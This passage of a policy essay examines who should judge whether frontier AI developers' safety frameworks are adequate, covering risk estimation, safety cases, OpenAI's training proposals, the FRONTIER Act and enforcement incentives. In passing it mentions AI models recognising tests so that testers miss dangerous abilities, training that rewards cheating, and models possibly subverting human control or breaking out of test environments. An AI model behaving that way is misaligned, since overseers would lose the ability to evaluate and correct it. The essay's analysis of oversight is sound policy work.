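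Many developers judge their own contribution by marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk at some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes their use of inconsistent baselines as a source of several difficulties peculiar to frontier AI. If the baseline includes competitors' models, five developers with equally capable models could each truthfully report that theirs adds almost no risk, however high the total has become.

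Only a reviewer who can see the whole industry can apply this standard. A reviewer with no power over Alder could only accept the excess or ask its rival, Birch, to offset it.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

Aircraft and reactor engineers can estimate small probabilities because they have decades of operating records and parts that fail in familiar ways. AI developers have neither, and they mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that these thresholds are proxies for the likelihood and severity of harm and don't measure either directly.

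Researchers have recently tried to connect capabilities to harm by modelling scenarios step by step. In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and colleagues gave experts a model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and asked them to estimate probabilities relevant to real attacks. Also in 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the probabilistic risk assessment that engineers use for nuclear plants. In their method, assessors place each risk in a band of likelihood and severity and record the evidence and assumptions behind their choice.

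An invented scenario shows both the value of this work and its limits. Experts expect two groups a year to try to make a pathogen with Birch's model. They estimate a 5% chance that a group gets past the safeguards, a 1% chance that the model's help then leads to a working weapon, and a 5% chance that the weapon causes a catastrophe:

2 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

If each of the four figures could be three times too high or too low, the answer could lie anywhere between about 1 in 250 and 1 in 1.6 million. The four errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, but a reviewer still could not say with confidence whether Birch was within a limit of 1 in 50,000. The calculation would still be useful because it shows which figures the experts disagree about, and a reviewer could test one of them directly by hiring people to try to get past the safeguards.

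Better tests may not narrow the range much. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evidence about AI risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. It also reports that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that risk management frameworks still have "limited quantitative benchmarks".

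Minor incidents can supply some of the missing data. Regulators can use OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control to roughly estimate how often its containment fails, if they also know how many tests it ran. Much less is known about how often such a failure would lead to a catastrophe.

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a sensible compromise in which companies would use a limit on risk to help choose their capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the thresholds, which are easier to test. A reviewer could also use rough risk estimates to compare developers. If Alder's risk appears to be a hundred times Birch's, the difference probably matters even if both figures are uncertain. But such rough estimates cannot justify fining a developer for exceeding a limit of 1 in 50,000.

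### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer must argue with evidence that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and a reviewer looks for gaps in the argument. The developer cannot proceed until it has persuaded the reviewer. This puts the burden of proof on the developer but does not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so a reviewer would still need a risk limit or some other standard to judge the developer's conclusion.

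*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument for an AI system's safety. A developer can argue that its AI is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, or that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause one. For much more powerful systems, a developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve, and the others require much more evidence about how models behave.

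Suppose Birch wants to continue a training run. In its safety case, it might claim that the agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors would catch them quickly if they did, and that the agents show no sign of trying. The evidence could be attempts to break out of the test environment, planted attacks to test the monitors, and a search of the agents' records. The reviewer might accept the first two claims but find that the search covered only a tenth of the records. Outsiders can test individual claims without taking over the decision. According to Zvi, Apollo Research is examining four claims at OpenAI, including claims about whether training gave models an incentive to subvert human control and whether any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable.

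On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that safety cases for AI training will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

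The guidelines are fairly concrete. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, try to break into their own test environments, and store agents' records where nobody can alter them. They should also track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which this would block a training run. The guidelines cover only training, not the use of models inside the company or their release. This limits what a finished safety case can show, because a safety case concerns a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. For example, an argument that a model is safe in a sealed environment does not establish that it is safe with access to the internet.

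All the reviewers in OpenAI's proposal work for the company. Several senior leaders, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would examine the safety case for each training run, and any of them could veto the run, as 杨 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026). Managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. An individual veto is a safeguard against a majority that wants to proceed, but the people who hold it depend on OpenAI for their jobs.

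OpenAI has since put part of this into practice. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development or deployment. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board oversees them.

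On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor their models. In News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company argues that common standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals.

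OpenAI suggests marking the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. It also cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as acknowledging that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

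A safety case can win approval for an unsafe system if nobody seriously tries to refute it, as happened in military aviation. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case that an independent adviser had endorsed. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. A developer that has already spent billions of dollars on a model would be under similar pressure to assume that the model is safe.

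### Which reviewers could apply which standards

The table assumes that embedded evaluators have broad access to a company, which OpenAI's first assessors do not, and that regulators can demand evidence.

| Standard | Grader using public documents | Embedded evaluator or auditor | Regulator | Court | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer practice or state of the art | Yes, for written commitments | Yes, including whether the company keeps them | Yes, and can set a fixed baseline | Yes, as evidence of reasonable care | Yes, if developers report in a common form |
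| Reasonable care | Poorly, without private cost and risk data | Can supply and check the figures | Yes, before harm occurs | Yes, usually after harm occurs | Only with data from governments |
| Due diligence | Only from public conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes, with disclosure of internal records | More easily for governments than for companies |
| Progression without backsliding | Yes | Yes, and can check the reasons for a change | Yes, and can allow exceptions | Only if a law or agreement forbids weakening | Yes |
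| Numerical limit or ALARP | Can check only whether the developer states a limit | Can test the developer's estimate | Best placed to set and apply a limit | Yes, if the law supplies the test | Could agree on a common limit |
| Safety case | Only if the developer publishes it | Yes, by testing individual claims | Yes, and can refuse to let a model proceed | With expert help, but often too late | Through national AI institutes |
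| Collective sufficiency | Roughly, by comparing frameworks | No, if it sees only one company | Yes, for developers in its jurisdiction | Rarely, since a case usually concerns a few defendants | Best placed, if all leading developers take part |

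## Arguments for and against giving outsiders the final say

Even if everyone agreed on a standard for safety frameworks, someone would still have to decide whether a particular framework meets it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, company leaders make that decision. Under binding adequacy review, an outside body would make it, and a developer whose framework failed would have to improve it or stop the work it covers. The case for giving outsiders this power depends on five premises:

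1. Developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own frameworks.
2. Outsiders can tell an adequate framework from an inadequate one.
3. Binding review will not lead developers to promise less.
4. Reviewers can stay independent of the companies they review.
5. The gain in safety exceeds the cost in delay and lost secrecy.

Someone who accepts only the first premise has a reason to want outside reviewers, but no reason yet to let them overrule the company.

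### Positions in autumn 2026

The most developed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, a federal official would license private "independent verification organizations", and each of the very largest developers would have to hire one. The verifier would judge adequacy by assessing whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill in September as pending before a House committee.

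CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. The company had not previously backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national rules and "meaningful action over policy perfection" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI has also asked Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes this as a reversal that brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic, which already supported tighter regulation.

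President Trump prefers companies to police themselves. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* quotes him praising "tremendous self-policing" and calling the White House Accord, which he and six executives signed in September, "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under the accord, each company will set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and a board committee. But Kumari's *US AI accord* explains that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop the standards.

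Others want the government to be able to stop a developer. Joseph Miller, who founded the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless the government steps in. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a forum post, argues that competition is weakening voluntary policies and that a regulator should be able to block a release.

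### Developers' conflict of interest

A developer that finds its own framework inadequate may have to delay its product. Brundage and colleagues compare self-assessment to students "grading their own homework" and say it has a poor record in other industries.

Defenders of self-policing reply that a disaster would hurt the developer too. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that public promises put a company's reputation at stake and that markets generally push companies to consider safety. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says many people at the company are genuinely trying to reduce risk.

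Good intentions do not remove the pressure to keep up with rivals, though. Wildeford himself calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but each can gain by being less careful than the others. He gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition among its reasons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a similar reason for the change of February 2026, saying unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). So the first premise holds even for a well-meaning company, which may be under pressure to make a decision it would rather not make.

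### Whether outsiders can recognise an adequate framework

Shortly before he joined Anthropic full-time, Karnofsky questioned the second premise in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), which compares AI with industries that have mature regulators. Nuclear regulators study a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators ask for trials that measure specified effects on health. AI, by contrast, could automate almost anything a human mind can do, so the list of possible dangers is long and vague. Many of the systems that worry people also do not exist yet, so nobody can study them.

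He thought reliable risk management could take decades to develop, and he disliked other people's proposals to halt AI or leave it unregulated until then. He proposed that companies treat their commitments like an early version of a software product, publishing something imperfect, finding out what went wrong and continuing to improve it. He thought critics would do better to ask how often a company revised its framework, and whether it resolved the questions it had left open, than to complain about a lack of rigour.

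Governments cannot revise their rules as easily, because every change to a law can start a new political fight. In his article for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky therefore suggested three more cautious options. A law could require general features such as third-party audits and leave the details to companies. An expert agency could start with only the power to publish advice and gain more if it earned credibility. Or a law could guide courts on which lawsuits to allow and leave them to judge each case. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, through whom he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

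One reply is that a reviewer can reject a terrible framework without knowing what the ideal one looks like. Any competent reviewer could see that Alder, the hypothetical developer that acts only if its model can shut down a national power grid, has set its threshold too high. The objection is much stronger against a reviewer who wants Birch, Alder's more careful rival, to lower a biology threshold slightly.

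Supporters of the FRONTIER Act also argue that the law can set a general goal without prescribing the method. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likes that competing verifiers could improve their methods. But unless the government decides what "acceptable" means, two verifiers could disagree about the same framework and both claim to have applied the law.

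Karnofsky's later position is less opposed to outside judgement than his 2024 article might suggest. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that if there were enough political will, he would recommend an "FDA-inspired regime" in which developers have to make the case that their risks are low but can choose how to make it. His main objection is to fixing detailed safeguards before anyone knows whether they are the right ones.

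### Whether enforcement punishes those who promise most

The third premise is the most doubtful, because a developer can avoid breaking promises by making fewer of them. Suppose Birch tests its models every three months and one test in ten is late. If it promises four tests a year in its framework, it can expect 0.4 breaches a year, or $400,000 in annual penalties at California's maximum of $1 million per violation. If it promised only one test a year but still ran four, it would almost never be in breach, and its models would be just as safe. Alder, which promises very little, would pay nothing in either case.

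Larger penalties give developers more reason to make their commitments vague. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is $1 million per violation per day. If a penalty on that scale applied to late tests, the eleven-day delay at Birch could cost it $11 million. Birch's lawyers would have a good reason to replace "every three months" with "regularly".

The best evidence that developers think this way comes from Karnofsky, who writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy at Anthropic if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable. He was describing public criticism, and the threat of a fine would presumably have made him even more cautious. This is one participant's recollection, and he has a financial interest in the company, but he also helped invent these policies.

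A less ambitious policy might have made Anthropic's models less safe. Karnofsky credits the original policy with making them much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required many teams to cooperate, including some with other priorities, and he thinks they succeeded because everyone knew the company had publicly committed to the goal. He is less sure that the result was worth all the effort, but his account shows that an ambitious promise can change what a company does even if nobody can enforce it.

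Companies can also separate their ambitions from their legal obligations. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Although this does not show that Anthropic weakened anything, a developer that feared enforcement could put cautious promises in the document that officials enforce and ambitious ones in another. Enforcement would then discourage ambitious promises less, but it would also achieve less because it would not cover them.

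The Paris Agreement offers only weak support for the objection. Far more states took on targets under it than under Kyoto, but it also let them choose those targets and had no penalties. Europe's approach to AI is more informative. The European Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the voluntary code of practice, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A company that signs gives officials a detailed list of things to check. In return, the Commission offers signatories "increased trust". A company that refuses to sign must still reduce systemic risk under the AI Act, so it gains less by refusing than it would if the code were the only source of obligations.

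The objection is therefore strongest against compliance review alone. If a regulator could also reject a framework for promising too little, Alder could no longer avoid penalties by promising less. For example, if every developer with a highly capable model had to test it at least every three months, Birch and Alder would face the same penalty for the same late test, even if one of them had promised only one test a year.

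The problem would return above the minimum, because if Birch promised monthly tests, it would again risk penalties that a less ambitious company avoided. A regulator could deal with this by fining developers only for falling below the minimum and requiring those that missed a higher target to say so and explain why. It could still penalise a developer that lied about its progress. Anthropic already treats the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in much this way. It says that they are not hard commitments, but that missing them would reflect poorly on the company.

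Developers might also worry that their voluntary practices will later become compulsory. Karnofsky originally hoped that such practices would become a "floor" for regulation. He has since found that policymakers are much more willing to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. A developer that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason not to be the first to adopt a safeguard. But a developer that has already paid for one has a reason to support regulation, because a new rule would make its rivals pay for it too. NDTV reports that critics close to the White House suspect the leading companies of this motive and argue that the rules these companies want would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors.

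Wildeford points out that negligence law also reduces the advantage of promising little, because courts look at what similar companies do. If most developers tested every three months, Alder's silence would not protect it in a lawsuit.

Enforcing only what each company promises probably discourages companies from setting ambitious targets. A common minimum would remove much of that effect, as long as companies did not pay fines for missing targets above it. No government has tried this with AI developers, so the third premise is a reasonable prediction at best.

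### Keeping reviewers independent

Reviewers may have ties to a company even if it does not pay them. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. Barring reviewers from owning shares would not deal with either problem.

Karnofsky also worries that reviewers may be unfair to the company. A reviewer with access to secrets can publish a damaging judgement, and the company may be unable to answer it without revealing those secrets. This matters much more if the judgement is binding. A fair system would need to let the company appeal to someone who can examine the confidential evidence.

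The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensing. Fathom argues that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". This should deter careless verifiers, but a framework's first failure may be a disaster, and revoking the licence afterwards would be too late to prevent it. Officials could find poor work sooner by repeating a random sample of reviews. They could also assign verifiers to developers, so that developers could not choose a lenient one.

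A government regulator would not depend on developers for business, but it might still go easy on them. An administration that wants its country's companies to beat China's could press the regulator to approve a weak framework. Supporters of private verifiers can reasonably argue that several organisations are harder to pressure than one agency. That claim is plausible if the law provides for appeals and checks on the verifiers, but much less plausible if each developer picks its own verifier.

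### Delay and secrecy

Patrick Hedger, policy director of the technology industry group NetChoice, warns in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the FRONTIER Act's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. The comparison is fair for ordinary business records but weaker for details that could help someone steal a model or get past its safeguards, because a single leak of those could be dangerous.

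Delay also harms the public. Wildeford cites the US National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. A full review under the act can take more than four or five years, and these reviews have delayed clean energy projects, so a law meant to protect the environment has sometimes harmed it. A slow review of AI models could likewise delay a model that would help find new medicines or defend computer systems.

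*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, making a related argument for releasing AI widely. They compare AI safeguards to better roads and seat belt laws, which made driving safer without stopping people from driving. But seat belt laws are compulsory, so the comparison is a better argument against a long ban than against binding rules.

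The main reply is that society may not get to learn from its first big mistake. Wildeford cites a dam that collapsed in 1911, killing 78 people and leading to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Legislators could learn from that disaster because it was local, whereas an AI catastrophe could affect billions of people at once.

The burden on developers would depend largely on what the reviewer had to approve. If it approved frameworks instead of individual models, a developer could release new models without asking again, as long as it followed the approved framework. A deadline for the reviewer's decision would limit the delay further. Developers would also lose less to competitors if all of them had to wait, although foreign companies might not have to. Whether giving outsiders the final say is worth the remaining burden depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can estimate well.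 It is easier to justify for the few developers with the most capable models than for the industry as a whole.

### A halt condition that depends on rivals

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on who has the power to object. Birch's framework requires it to withdraw a model if the matching safeguards are not ready. On 1 March, Birch weakens this commitment so that it will withdraw the model only if no rival offers a comparable one with weaker safeguards. On 1 June, tests show that Birch's newest model, which is on sale, has reached the biology threshold. The safeguards are not ready, and Alder sells what seems to be a comparable model with only a word filter. Birch therefore keeps selling its model, which the old framework would have required it to withdraw.

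Birch's argument is reasonable, because its customers might move to Alder. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, suggested "escape clauses" for a similar situation, which would let a company stop keeping its commitments if a developer without such commitments was close to building more capable models. But Karnofsky also says it is very hard for a company to know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are, so Birch may be relying on a guess about Alder.

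| Division of authority | Who could object | When | With what effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Anyone, in public; the Attorney General, if Birch makes a false statement or gives no justification | Once Birch publishes the change | Bad publicity, or a penalty for the false or missing statement; the new condition stands |
| Private certification with legal protection | The certifier | When Birch reports the change or renews its certificate | Birch loses its protection in court unless another certifier approves the change |
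| Regulator that judges content, subject to court review | The regulator; Birch may appeal | Before the change takes effect | The old condition stays in force unless the regulator or a court allows the change |
| Experts find facts, a public body sets the standard, courts order remedies | The public body, using the experts' findings | Once the experts find that Birch does not meet the standard | A court can order Birch to withdraw the model until the safeguards are ready |

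**Disclosure only.** Under a law like California's SB 53, Birch would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Critics could argue, as Oliver Habryka did about Anthropic, that Birch should have made a conditional promise from the start if that was what it meant. But Birch would not be in breach in June, because it would be following its current framework. If the model had reached the threshold in February, the old text would have applied and the Attorney General could have sought a penalty. A developer that expects to breach its framework therefore has a reason to rewrite it beforehand.

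**Private certification with legal protection.** Early drafts of California's SB 813 would have let courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A strict certifier could make Birch keep the old halt condition or lose its certificate. But if Birch found a lenient certifier, anyone harmed by the model would be worse off than under disclosure alone. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided that auditors follow established best practices.

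A regulator that judges the content of frameworks could ask why Birch wants the change and then look at Alder. If it has power over both companies, it could make Alder add biology safeguards, which would remove Birch's reason for weakening its own. If Alder is abroad, the regulator would have to decide whether withdrawing Birch's model would reduce the danger or only move its customers to Alder. It could require Birch to prove that the two models are comparable before allowing the exception. On appeal, a court would check whether the regulator had stayed within its powers and given adequate reasons. However, the regulator might keep a bad rule in force, as it might have done with Anthropic's old pledge to pause.

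A public body, experts and courts could share the final say. The public body would set the rule in advance. It might, for example, allow a developer to rely on a rival's conduct only if the developer's own model added almost no risk. Experts with access to both Alder and Birch would then test their models. If they found that Alder's model was much worse at biology than Birch had assumed, Birch could not rely on Alder's conduct, and a judge could order Birch to withdraw its model without deciding how good a biology filter should be. This would require less technical competence from judges than assessing the whole framework. But Birch could keep selling the model during the case unless the judge issued a preliminary injunction. The arrangement would also fail if the public body never set the rule.

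The FRONTIER Act combines parts of these arrangements. Licensed verifiers would both find the facts and judge adequacy, and the US Attorney General could seek penalties. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" (Lori Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Birch's wording change in March would probably not meet that definition, though its unprotected model in June might. Between those dates, much would depend on whether Birch's verifier was willing to call the new halt condition inadequate.

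The bill would also override new state requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Trahan as saying that developers need "a single, clear national standard". States would keep their authority over consumer protection, so a state could probably still sue Birch for misleading the public about the change. But if a lenient federal verifier approved the new condition, a state could not pass its own audit law to get a second opinion.
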